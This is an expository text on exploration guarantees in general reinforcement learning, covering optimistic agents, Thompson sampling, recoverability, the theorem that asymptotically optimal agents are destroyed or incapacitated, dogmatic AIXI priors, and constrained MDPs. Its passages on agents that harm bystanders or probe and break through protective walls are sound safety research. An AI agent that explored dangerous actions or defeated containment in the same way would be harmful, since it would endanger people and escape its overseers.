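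An example from Leike's thesis shows why an agent may have to keep giving up reward to explore. The agent can stay where it is for a small reward, or walk down a corridor that takes a whole effective horizon to cross. In one environment, the door at the far end stays locked forever. In the others, it unlocks at step 1, 2, 3, and so on, and leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. An agent that finds the door locked at step 1,000 doesn't know whether it will unlock at step 1,001, and can find out only by walking the whole corridor again. If it ever stops checking, it will miss the larger reward in environments where the door unlocks after its last check.

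A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring. Leike cites a theorem by Orseau showing that, in classes that include all computable environments, the agent's value can stay 1/2 below the optimal value forever if the environment changes afterwards. Strong optimality is even harder to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy achieves it in the class of all computable environments, and in 2016 Leike and colleagues left open whether a randomized policy could.

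### Optimism with a finite list of deterministic environments

The simplest optimistic agent starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one, and acts as if the most favourable environment on the list were the true one. It deletes any environment that an observation or reward contradicts. If it deletes the one it was acting on, it switches to the most favourable of the rest.

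Sunehag and Hutter prove that from some step on, this agent acts exactly optimally, given its history. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, and the true one always stays, so the contradictions must end. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its favoured hypothesis predicts. These are worth at least as much as the best policy would earn in the true environment, because the agent chose the most favourable hypothesis from a set that included the true environment. The favoured hypothesis may still be false, but only about the results of actions the agent never takes.

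The proof also bounds the number of errors, meaning steps at which the agent's value falls more than ε short of the best. Every error happens within one effective horizon before a contradiction, so K contradictions allow at most K·ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) errors. K is at most the number of environments minus one. With ten environments, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent makes at most 4,144 errors.

This bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, which makes it useless for a class of realistic size, but no agent can do better in general. Sunehag and Hutter therefore consider classes built from laws. A law is a partial hypothesis that predicts only some features of the next observation, given the history and the action. A set of laws defines an environment if it covers every feature and its laws never conflict. A single failed prediction refutes a law and every environment that depends on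 it.

Suppose that each observation is the same unknown string of 20 bits. There are 1,048,576 such environments, but only 40 laws, since each law gives the value of one bit. The limit on the number of contradictions falls from 1,048,575 to 20. (In this toy case a single observation reveals the whole string, but the bound holds for any class with the same numbers of laws.)

### Random outcomes and larger classes

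If outcomes are random, observations may never rule out a false hypothesis, so the agent needs a rule for discarding improbable ones. Sunehag and Hutter's agent compares how probable the observations so far are under each candidate environment. It discards an environment when this probability falls to a fraction z of the highest one. With z = 0.001, the agent discards an environment if the observations are 1,000 times less probable under it than under the best candidate.

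The rule may discard the true environment by chance. For any one wrong environment, the chance that it ever appears 1/z times more probable than the true one is at most z. With n environments, n − 1 are wrong, so the agent keeps the true one forever with probability at least 1 − z(n − 1), which is 99.1% for ten environments and z = 0.001. If the agent does keep it, then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which the agent's value stays within ε of the optimal value.

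The proof depends on a theorem about merging opinions. With probability 1, each false environment either becomes so improbable that the agent drops it, or its predictions under the agent's policy converge to those of the true environment. The agent's policy therefore eventually has nearly the same value in all the remaining environments. Its value in the most favourable one is at least as high as the best value achievable in the true environment, so the policy must be nearly optimal there too.

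Like UCRL2's error rate, z does not limit the chance of entering a trap. A smaller z also keeps false but favourable hypotheses on the list for longer.

The class of all MDPs with a given number of states is infinite but compact, so finitely many of its members can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. The designer can run the finite algorithm on these representatives and accept that accuracy. To eventually get within every ε, Sunehag and Hutter have the agent also keep every environment within a certain distance of a surviving one. This distance must shrink to zero but stay large enough to retain the true environment with a given probability p. Their example of constructing such a distance uses ergodic MDPs, which contain no traps.

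For a countable class of environments, the agent starts with a few as hypotheses and adds others from a numbered list. It counts the steps at which its current hypotheses differ on the value of its policy, and adds an environment whenever this count is below a threshold that grows with time. If the threshold grows slowly, the agent makes fewer errors in the long run but takes longer to add the true environment.

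| Class | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | Contains the truth | Exactly optimal from some step on, with a bound on errors |
| Built from deterministic laws | Contains the truth; the laws in an environment never conflict | A bound on errors in terms of the number of laws |
| Finite, random | Contains the truth | Eventually within any ε, with probability at least 1 − z(n − 1) |
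| Compact, random | Contains the truth; a suitable shrinking distance exists; probability ratios converge | Eventually within any ε, with probability p |
| Countable, deterministic | Contains the truth; the budget grows more slowly than time | Weak asymptotic optimality |
| Countable, random | No hypothesis rules out anything that can happen; one is always at least as favourable as the truth | Errors limited by the number of disagreements plus a constant |

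Sunehag and Hutter state the two results for countable classes at γ = 0, where the agent cares only about its next reward, and explain how to extend them to larger γ. Traps don't matter to the agent at γ = 0 because they only reduce later rewards. In the random case, they could not show that the average number of disagreements goes to zero, so even weak optimality remained unproved.

A designer can sometimes add a false hypothesis to make sure that at least one is favourable enough. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, six squares lie in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0. The four squares in the middle give −1, and the far end gives either +1 or −1. A Bayesian agent that considers both cases equally likely stays put if its discount factor is only moderately high. Adding an environment with a huge reward at the far end makes the agent cross, so it discovers the +1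 if it is there. But the added environment would also make the agent cross if the far end were a trap.

### Thompson sampling: draw an environment and stay with it

Leike and colleagues' agent uses a prior that gives positive probability to every environment in a countable class. It samples an environment from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon before sampling again.

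The fraction ε_t of the remaining discount weight that lies beyond this horizon shrinks to zero over time. With γ = 0.99, the agent keeps the same draw for 459 steps when ε_t is 0.01, and for 688 steps when it is 0.001. This gives the agent time to finish exploring. If it drew again at every step, it would often turn back halfway down the corridor.

This agent is provably asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The environments may be random, be partly hidden from the agent and contain traps. The discount weights need only have a finite sum.

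Leike explains the idea by sorting the hypotheses into three groups. Those in the first group have a best policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Those in the second predict too much reward, and the agent gathers evidence against them when it earns less than predicted. Those in the third predict too little. The agent may learn nothing by acting on these, but it sometimes draws from the first group instead and then earns more than the third group predicted.

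With random rewards, a disappointing result may just be bad luck, so the actual proof uses a different argument. First, the posterior probability of the truth does not go to zero. Second, the hypotheses that keep some probability come to agree with the truth about the agent's own behaviour. This second step follows from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that Sunehag and Hutter also use.

Agreement about the agent's own behaviour isn't enough, since a hypothesis could be right about everything the agent does and wrong about a better policy that the agent never tries. If a surviving hypothesis always has a probability of at least w, however, the agent draws it twice in a row with probability at least w². When it does, it follows that hypothesis's best policy throughout the period that matters. Any disagreement about that policy therefore also appears as disagreement about the agent's own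 behaviour, reduced by a factor of at most 1/w². As the disagreement about the agent's behaviour vanishes, the disagreement about the policy must vanish too.

The optimal policy for the true environment has nearly the same value in the environment the agent has drawn. The agent follows the policy that is optimal in the drawn environment, so its policy has at least as high a value there. The agent's policy also has nearly the same value in the true environment, so it is nearly optimal there.

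The proof needs no assumption about traps because the agent has a fixed chance of trying every surviving policy, including those that lead into a trap.

### Why the gap may never close for good

The theorem establishes optimality in mean, and Leike and colleagues show that their agent does not achieve the strong form. In their example, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 per step for staying at the start. A door lies two moves away, and each move towards it gives no reward. The door never unlocks in the true environment, but for each time step the class also contains an environment in which the door unlocks at that step.

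Each failed attempt rules out only the hypotheses in which the door should already have been open. Infinitely many others remain, so with probability 1 the agent keeps making new attempts. After the first move of each attempt, the agent would do best to turn back, but it continues because it is committed to the environment it sampled. The gap at that point is at least (γ − γ²)/2, which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9. The expected gap goes to zero because attempts become less and less probable, but the gap during an actual attempt does not shrink.

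### Recoverability and sublinear regret

Asymptotic optimality says nothing about rewards lost along the way. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the true environment is recoverable, so that the cost of even the worst past behaviour fades. Formally, write E*[V*(h_t)] for the expected best value still available at time t after following the optimal policy, and E^π[V*(h_t)] for the same quantity after following some other policy π. The assumption is then

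sup_π |E*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞.

The theorem also requires that every discount weight be positive, that the weights never increase, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than t. If a time step had zero weight, the agent could waste it without reducing its discounted return. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, the agent could spend a constant fraction of its time exploring. Under these conditions, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including the Thompson sampling agent, has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment.

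Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose a bad policy can always leave the agent ten steps from the only place with reward, where it can get 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 9.6% of the remaining value by walking back, whether it starts at step 100 or step 1,000,000. Because this loss never shrinks, the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent can always return. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t instead, for which the effective horizon grows roughly as √t. The share of value lost to a ten-step walk then shrinks over time, and every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent cannot fully observe its state.

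Without recoverability, even the optimal policy can have linear regret, because discounting gives less weight to later rewards. For example, an agent might have to choose between a reward of 0.4 on every step and a single reward of 1 followed by nothing. With γ = 0.5, the single reward has the higher discounted value, 0.5 against 0.4. An agent that knows the environment perfectly therefore takes the single reward and forgoes 0.4 on every later step.

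### The guarantee in the two-action example

In the two-action example, action *a* gives a reward of 0.6 each round, and action *b* leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 forever. Suppose *b* leads to 0. The optimistic agent takes *b* in the first round, which counts as one error. Every policy then has value 0, so the agent is optimal from then on and makes no more errors. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound in Sunehag and Hutter's theorem is 460 errors, so the agent does very well by this measure despite getting no reward.

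The Thompson sampling agent takes longer. Its probability of having taken *b* reaches 95% only after 300 draws, or about 138,000 rounds if it stays with each draw for 459 rounds. Before the first draw, its expected gap is about 0.006, because it has a 1% chance of losing 0.6. After 300 draws, the expected gap falls to about 0.0003, but only because the agent is 95% likely to be in the trap already, where the gap is zero.

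An agent that always takes *a* would avoid the trap, but it is not asymptotically optimal, because its gap stays at 0.4 forever if the good hypothesis is true. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe the dilemma informally in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*: "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." They add that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore any trap, since it might contain treasure. A later theorem makes this remark precise for agents that are destroyed or incapacitated.

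Unlike UCRL2's diameter, recoverability distinguishes the two hypotheses, though the agent cannot know in advance which is true. If *b* is good, the agent can still obtain a value of 1 whatever it has done before, so the environment is recoverable and the agent's regret is sublinear. If *b* is bad, taking it permanently reduces the best available value from 0.6 to 0, so the environment is not recoverable and the regret theorem does not apply.

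Both agents would also ignore a safe test. Suppose there is a third action, "inspect", which pays nothing for one round but reveals what *b* does. The best policy takes *b* at once if *b* is good and takes *a* forever if *b* is bad. Inspecting wastes a round under either hypothesis, so an agent that always acts on a single hypothesis never does it. The Bayes-optimal agent does inspect when γ = 0.999, because inspecting first is worth about 0.603, while always taking *a* is worth 0.6. Leike and colleagues cite a finding by Lattimore and Szepesvári about the same weakness in a bandit problem, where the most efficient way to explore is to take actions already known to be inferior.

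Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that their bounds have limits, since an agent with a chance to destroy itself can be optimal from then on by taking it. They therefore also require the agent to be rational, in a sense weak enough to allow optimism. A strictly rational agent judges every bet by a single probability distribution, whereas theirs may hold a set of distributions and accepts a bet if at least one of them gives it a positive expected value. This requirement rules out exploring an option worth at most 0.3 when another is worth at least 0.7, but it does not rule out *b*.

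Sunehag and Hutter also suggest that the agent first discard every action that would lead to disaster in some environment in its class, and then choose optimistically among the rest. This filter works in the two-action example because only *a* remains, though the agent gives up 0.4 reward per round if *b* was good. In the heaven-or-hell problem, where either action might be the fatal one, the filter removes both. They concede that the agent would then have to consider both again.

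### Why there are no rates

The theorem for Thompson sampling gives no time by which the agent will be close to optimal. The class may contain environments that behave identically for an arbitrarily long time before they differ, and the agent may give the true environment an extremely low probability.

The locked door shows how long the wait can be. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to a door that never unlocks, 1/4 to one that unlocks at step 1, 1/8 to step 2, and so on. The agent finds the door locked at step 30, and the door unlocks at step 31. The hypotheses in which it unlocks after step 30 now have a combined probability of less than one in a billion, so on average the agent needs more than a billion draws before it tries again. The theorem still holds because this delay is finite. A prior that falls more steeply would make the delay longer, so no single time limit covers every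 environment and every prior.

Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible without further assumptions, and suggest looking for them in particular classes. They also leave open the case of uncountable classes, where the true environment typically has prior probability zero and their proof fails. They point out that neither asymptotic optimality nor sublinear regret depends on what the agent does in any finite initial period, so an agent that satisfies them can be arbitrarily lazy. It can also do arbitrary damage in that period if the environment is recoverable or the measure counts only what is still achievable afterwards.

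## The theorem that asymptotically optimal agents are destroyed or incapacitated

Leike and colleagues remarked in passing that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) turned the remark into a theorem. It concerns agents that are guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. If such an agent can never settle into near-perfect rewards in the true environment, then with probability 1 either something destroys it or destruction becomes permanently impossible for it to reach, which the paper calls incapacitation.

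### Events that stay within reach

The theorem applies to any event, meaning any set of complete, infinite histories. "The robot drives off the loading ramp" is an event, and so is "the reward is 0 from some step on". Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because every simple definition has awkward cases. For example, an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine after the first one fails, and some people would say it had survived. The proof only requires that some set of histories match the reader's idea of destruction.

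An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are

- a situation that a program can recognize from the history, and that recurs infinitely often,
- a computable policy without randomness,
- a number of steps k, and
- a probability ε above 0,

such that following the policy for k steps from that situation always causes the event with probability at least ε. For the robot, the situation might be "within ten metres of the ramp", the policy "drive straight at the edge", k = 20 and ε = 0.9. The robot need not intend to do this. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

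### The No Heaven assumption

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. In symbols, lim sup V^π(h) < 1 with probability 1 as the history h grows. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. It still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, a reward that alternates between 1 and 0 has a value of about 1/2 when γ is close to 1.

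The proof needs this assumption because an agent that receives maximal rewards forever has nothing to gain by exploring. Designers could deliberately violate the assumption by promising the agent near-maximal rewards forever and making sure it recognized the promise. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent could then stop exploring, but this would basically freeze its policy.

### Why the agent must try everything

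The main step is the Try Everything lemma, which applies to strongly asymptotically optimal agents under the No Heaven assumption. If a recognizable situation recurs infinitely often, then for any computable deterministic policy and any number of steps, such an agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for that many steps from that situation infinitely often.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single action. Suppose a robot passes a red button infinitely often but presses it only three times.

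1. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth press, after which every reward is 1.
2. This environment is computable, since a program can simulate the true environment, count the presses and switch at the fourth. The robot's guarantee must therefore hold there too.
3. The robot never presses a fourth time, so its observations fit both environments equally well, and it behaves the same way in both.
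4. In the imagined environment, the best achievable value is 1 every time the robot passes the button. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value eventually stays below 1 by some margin.
5. The gap between the two values therefore does not go to zero in the imagined environment, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

Randomizing doesn't help the robot. If it kept a fixed chance of pressing on each pass, it would eventually press. If it never presses again, its chance of pressing must shrink to zero, and such a small chance of paradise adds almost nothing to its value. The same argument applies to any number of presses, not just three. For every n, the probability that the robot stops after exactly n presses is zero, so the probability that it ever stops is zero.

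The argument extends to longer sequences by induction. The robot takes the first step of a sequence infinitely often, by the argument above. Each time, a second step would complete a pair, and in some computable environment the next completed pair leads to paradise. So the robot must also complete the pair infinitely often, then sequences of three, and so on.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

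### From trying everything to destruction

Suppose that destruction is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent follows the destructive policy for k steps infinitely often. Infinitely many of these attempts do not overlap, and each of those destroys the agent with probability at least ε. The chance of surviving N of them is therefore at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.001, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

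When action *b* is fatal, the two-action example satisfies the No Heaven assumption because no policy earns more than 0.6 per step. Action *b* also remains available until the agent takes it.

The proof holds whether or not the event reduces the agent's reward. A warehouse robot with this guarantee will therefore eventually run somebody over, unless that event becomes inaccessible, even if collisions carry a large penalty. The penalty makes a collision worse in the true environment, but the agent must still consider a computable environment in which the next collision leads to very high reward.

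### The version for weakly optimal agents

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap on average, so it can ignore opportunities that are rare enough. If the robot passes the button only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can refuse every time without affecting its long-run average. The theorem for weakly optimal agents therefore requires the dangerous situation to occur regularly, so that its share of all steps stays above some positive level in the long run. Under this theorem, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

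The published proof has a flaw when the event takes several steps to bring about. It shows that the agent cannot regularly stop one step short of completing the sequence, but then wrongly infers that the agent can stop short only finitely often. The agent might instead start the sequence more and more rarely and stop short each time, which would still let its average gap go to zero. The flaw does not matter when a single action is enough, and short sequences can be handled separately. For example, with γ = 0.99, a paradise ten steps away is worth at least 0.90 at the start of the sequence. An agent whose current value is 0.6 therefore loses about 0.3 whenever it does not start the sequence, and it cannot do that regularly.

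### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues name three agents that explore enough to bring this fate on themselves.

**Inq**, from an earlier paper by the same three authors, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents Inq as the first agent proved strongly asymptotically optimal in general environments. Its policy is randomized, so Inq also answers the question that Leike and colleagues left open in 2016.

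**BayesExp** is weakly asymptotically optimal and explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. Leike and Hutter had already warned in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues describe **Thompson sampling** as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean and left the weak form open. The red-button argument still works for optimality in mean if the button is always within reach. If the agent had even a 10% chance of never pressing the button again, its expected gap from the optimal value in the imagined environment could not go to zero. The sampling procedure itself leads to the same result if the prior includes that environment,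 because the agent keeps a fixed chance of drawing that environment until it presses the button.

Cohen and colleagues also ran approximate versions of all three agents on a 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. Over 20 simulations, the agents explored until they fell into traps, and all did worse than Mentee, an agent from the same paper that leaves exploration to a mentor. The experiment illustrates the danger but tests the theorem only loosely, because the agents considered only possible maps of the grid and planned six steps ahead.

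The theorem doesn't apply to every learning agent, because the proof requires the imagined environment to be in the hypothesis class, and a narrower class may not contain it. If every hypothesis in the class implies that driving off the ramp is fatal, an agent can be asymptotically optimal for that class without ever doing so. But to choose such a class, the designer must already know that the ramp is dangerous. Even in the two-action example, where the class has only two members, the agent has to take *b* because *b* leads to a paradise in one of them.

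Asymptotic optimality does not depend on any finite initial period, so the theorem gives no deadline for destruction and no probability that a robot running for a year will be destroyed. The theorem applies only to asymptotically optimal agents, and other agents may be safer or less safe.

Cohen and colleagues consider their theorem more substantial than the known result that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps, because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement. They also argue that assuming there are no traps is riskier than most simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically if a mistake is irreversible.

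### Does incapacitation weaken the result?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great many abilities before becoming unable to self-destruct, though they concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself. Catt's thesis abstract puts it more strongly, describing incapacitation as "essentially it will die".

The formal definition also includes much milder outcomes, such as engineers walling off the loading ramp or the danger fading without disappearing. Suppose the robot becomes sturdier over time, so that driving off the ramp at step t destroys it with probability 1/t². No fixed ε > 0 is a lower bound on these probabilities, so the robot's destruction counts as inaccessible. Yet a robot that drives off the ramp at every step from step 10 onwards survives forever with probability 0.9, and if it survives,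 it is not incapacitated in the ordinary sense.

These milder outcomes are not very reassuring, because the agent also tries every way of undoing its protection. If the robot always has at least a 1% chance of breaking through the wall, the ramp is still accessible, since "break through the wall, then drive off" is just a longer policy. The wall must therefore withstand everything the robot can do, for ever. A sealed simulator may be that secure, but it is hard to see what could protect an agent with wide powers in the outside world so reliably. The proof does not show that destruction will remain possible, but Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought it rather unlikely that it would become physically impossible, and so expected the agent to be destroyed eventually.

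### The Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

An obvious way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to give up asymptotic optimality and use a Bayes-optimal agent. The best-known example is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000 and which no computer can run exactly. Its prior is *universal*, meaning that it gives every computable environment a positive probability.

Cohen and colleagues use an example with two actions and γ = 0.9 to show how such an agent stops exploring. The safe action always yields a reward of 1/2. The other action yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it yields 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible start step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1.

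At step 0, the uncertain action pays 1 for ever with probability 1/4. Otherwise the agent loses one reward and can go back to the safe action, which is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the action once is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. So the Bayes-optimal agent must explore at some point.

Now suppose that the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every start step up to 100, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

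(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

even if the action would now pay for ever in every remaining case. That is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action. Since the safe action pays 1/2 under every hypothesis, the agent learns nothing from it, its beliefs stay the same, and it never explores again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 or later is enough to stop it for good.

If the uncertain action starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and forgoes 0.5 per step forever. This failure exempts it from the theorem. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent to decide at some point that more exploration isn't worth the risk. In this example, however, another attempt risks only one reward. The agent stops because the chance of success is too small to justify losing that reward. The same comparison can lead an agent to gamble, as in the original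 two-action example once the good hypothesis is likely enough.

### A bad prior can lock in almost any policy

Since a Bayes-optimal agent's caution comes from its prior, the wrong prior can make it cautious about the wrong things. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior under which a Bayes-optimal agent follows that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a chosen threshold ε.

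The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior and adds one punishing environment. While the agent follows the chosen policy, this environment produces the observations and rewards that the ordinary prior predicts. After the first deviation, every reward is 0. The new prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation will make all later rewards 0.

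This belief never changes while the agent obeys, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions about obedient behaviour. A deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, because only the remaining 1% of belief allows any reward after it. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even if another policy would earn nearly 1.

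The dogmatic prior does not exclude any environment. With ε = 0.01, each one keeps at least 1/200 of its former weight, and a modest amount of evidence could offset that reduction. The agent never collects this evidence because it would have to deviate from its policy to do so. It therefore keeps wrongly expecting bad outcomes from any other behavior, even if its predictions about its own policy become excellent.

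With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine that pays more than nothing on average. In a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can stay with a policy that gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. The policy can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter proved that, for every computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI's value as close as desired to the policy's value in every environment. In the two-action example, one universal prior therefore makes AIXI take *b* immediately, and another makes it take *a* forever. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

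The problem extends beyond AIXI. In Leike and Hutter's proof, the punishing environment copies the prior's average prediction, so that average must belong to the hypothesis class. Leike later removed this requirement by giving each environment its own punishing counterpart. But the construction fails if the class contains no hells. For ergodic MDPs with an ever-growing effective horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy is even strongly asymptotically optimal. The construction can also fail if the agent is very short-sighted. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting bits, since the threat of a later hell does not deter it.

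Leike and Hutter call their bad priors unnatural, but they found no accepted definition of a natural prior, and the attempt they discuss, by Müller, had failed. A less contrived prior can also do damage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes tests with two slot machines, one of which could be a trap. Bayesian agents that started with the false belief that the world was mostly safe kept playing the trapped machine, which had the higher reward, and often suffered a catastrophe. This happened both when they chose the machine that looked best and when they used Thompson sampling.

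The usual remedy for a bad prior is more exploration. Leike and Hutter suggest it, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to do it. But exploring enough to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment again puts the agent in danger of destruction.

### Objections in the forum discussion

Cohen introduced the paper in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and summed up his attitude as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommended leaving exploration to a person or another trusted entity. One reader asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so one can't say much about how far a Bayesian agent will explore. He agreed that such an agent handles the trade-off between learning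 and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that it would strike the right balance. He added that human "parents" could guide it towards situations where the trade-off is less severe.

Another reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know that this won't happen, the reader argued, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The proof is limited in the way the reader suggested, since it fails once the designer excludes the imagined paradises. Cohen's answer is convincing only for dangers the designer cannot exclude in the same way, such as an untested chemical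 reaction.

Shah argued that an agent with a good model of the world can do some exploration safely, by looking for things it is uncertain about but confident will do no permanent harm. For example, he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is quite sure they won't poison him. This is compatible with the theorem, since an agent that limits itself to such exploration gives up asymptotic optimality. It also needs to know beforehand which foods are poisonous. Another commenter pointed out that toddlers don't know this, and that adults have to protect them from plants, animals and electrical sockets. The paper ends with a similar comparison: parents make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck.

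Another commenter concluded that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement, and asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful without falling back on maximizing expected utility. Cohen didn't think there was a good answer. His only suggestion was the theorem that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. The commenter proposed comparing an agent with the best algorithm in some limited class, but noted that an obvious class, such as all algorithms that run in a reasonable time, includes one that happens to choose the best actions by luck. No agent that has to learn can be sure of matching that algorithm.

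## Constrained MDPs: optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Cohen and colleagues showed that a large penalty for collisions does not stop an asymptotically optimal agent from causing one. A constrained MDP replaces the penalty with a limit. It measures harm as a separate signal, called the cost, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below the limit.

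Because constrained MDPs have a separate cost signal, confidence bounds can also make an agent cautious. In UCRL2, they draw the agent towards actions it has rarely tried. An agent that adds a margin to its cost estimates avoids such actions until it has evidence that their cost is low enough. Many algorithms combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, and they differ mainly in how they treat unknown costs.

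### Reward, cost and a limit

Most of the theorems concern episodes of H steps, with a reset after each episode. Every step produces a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1. For example, the cost might be 1 if a robot bumps into somebody and 0 otherwise. A policy satisfies the constraint if its expected total cost per episode is at most the limit τ. Regret is measured against the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

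This benchmark often has to be random. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a long route, which earns 6 and never causes a collision, or a short one, which earns 10 and causes 0.5 collisions on average, and the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per episode. If the robot always takes the same route, it has to take the long one and earns 6. If it takes the short route with probability 0.2 in each episode, it still meets the limit and earns 6.8 on average.

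The usual way to plan in an ordinary MDP is to work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state separately. This doesn't work with a limit on total expected cost, because whether the agent can take a risk in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the risks it takes in all the others. The standard solution is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Its unknowns are the probabilities that the agent is in a given state at a given step and takes a given action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the limit becomes one more linear constraint.

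All this assumes that the agent knows the environment. A learning agent must estimate the costs and transition probabilities from data, so it cannot tell exactly which policies satisfy the constraint.

### Optimism about cost lets violations add up

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) adapts UCRL2 directly to this problem. Before each episode, its algorithm, OptCMDP, assumes the lowest costs and most favourable transition probabilities within the margins of error, then finds the best policy that meets the cost limit under these assumptions.

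Optimism about cost is meant to keep the agent from ruling out the best permissible policy. If the true environment lies within the margins, the agent always judges that policy permissible, so the usual proof for optimistic algorithms still works.

The same proof also bounds the violations. The agent's policy meets the limit in the optimistic model, so in the true environment it can exceed the limit by at most the difference between its costs in the two. That difference shrinks as the agent gathers data. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the regret and the total violation over K episodes are at most of order H²√(S³AK), up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with K. Here S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

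The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, but the total may grow forever. With six states, two actions and 20 steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is larger than the greatest possible violation for about the first 170,000 episodes.

For OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues bound the total excess cost, counting only episodes that exceed the limit. For two other algorithms that need less computation, they could bound only the signed sum, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it. Suppose the limit is 0.2, and the agent's policies have expected costs of 0.6, 0 and 0 in three episodes. The excess is 0.4, but the signed sum is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Offsetting is harmless if the cost is electricity, but if the cost is injuries, episodes without injuries don't undo those in other episodes.

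### Pessimism about cost needs a safe place to start

To keep every policy within the limit, the agent has to be pessimistic about cost. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm, OptPess-LP, that does this while staying optimistic about reward. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and a penalty to its estimated cost, and both are larger for actions the agent has seldom tried. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit.

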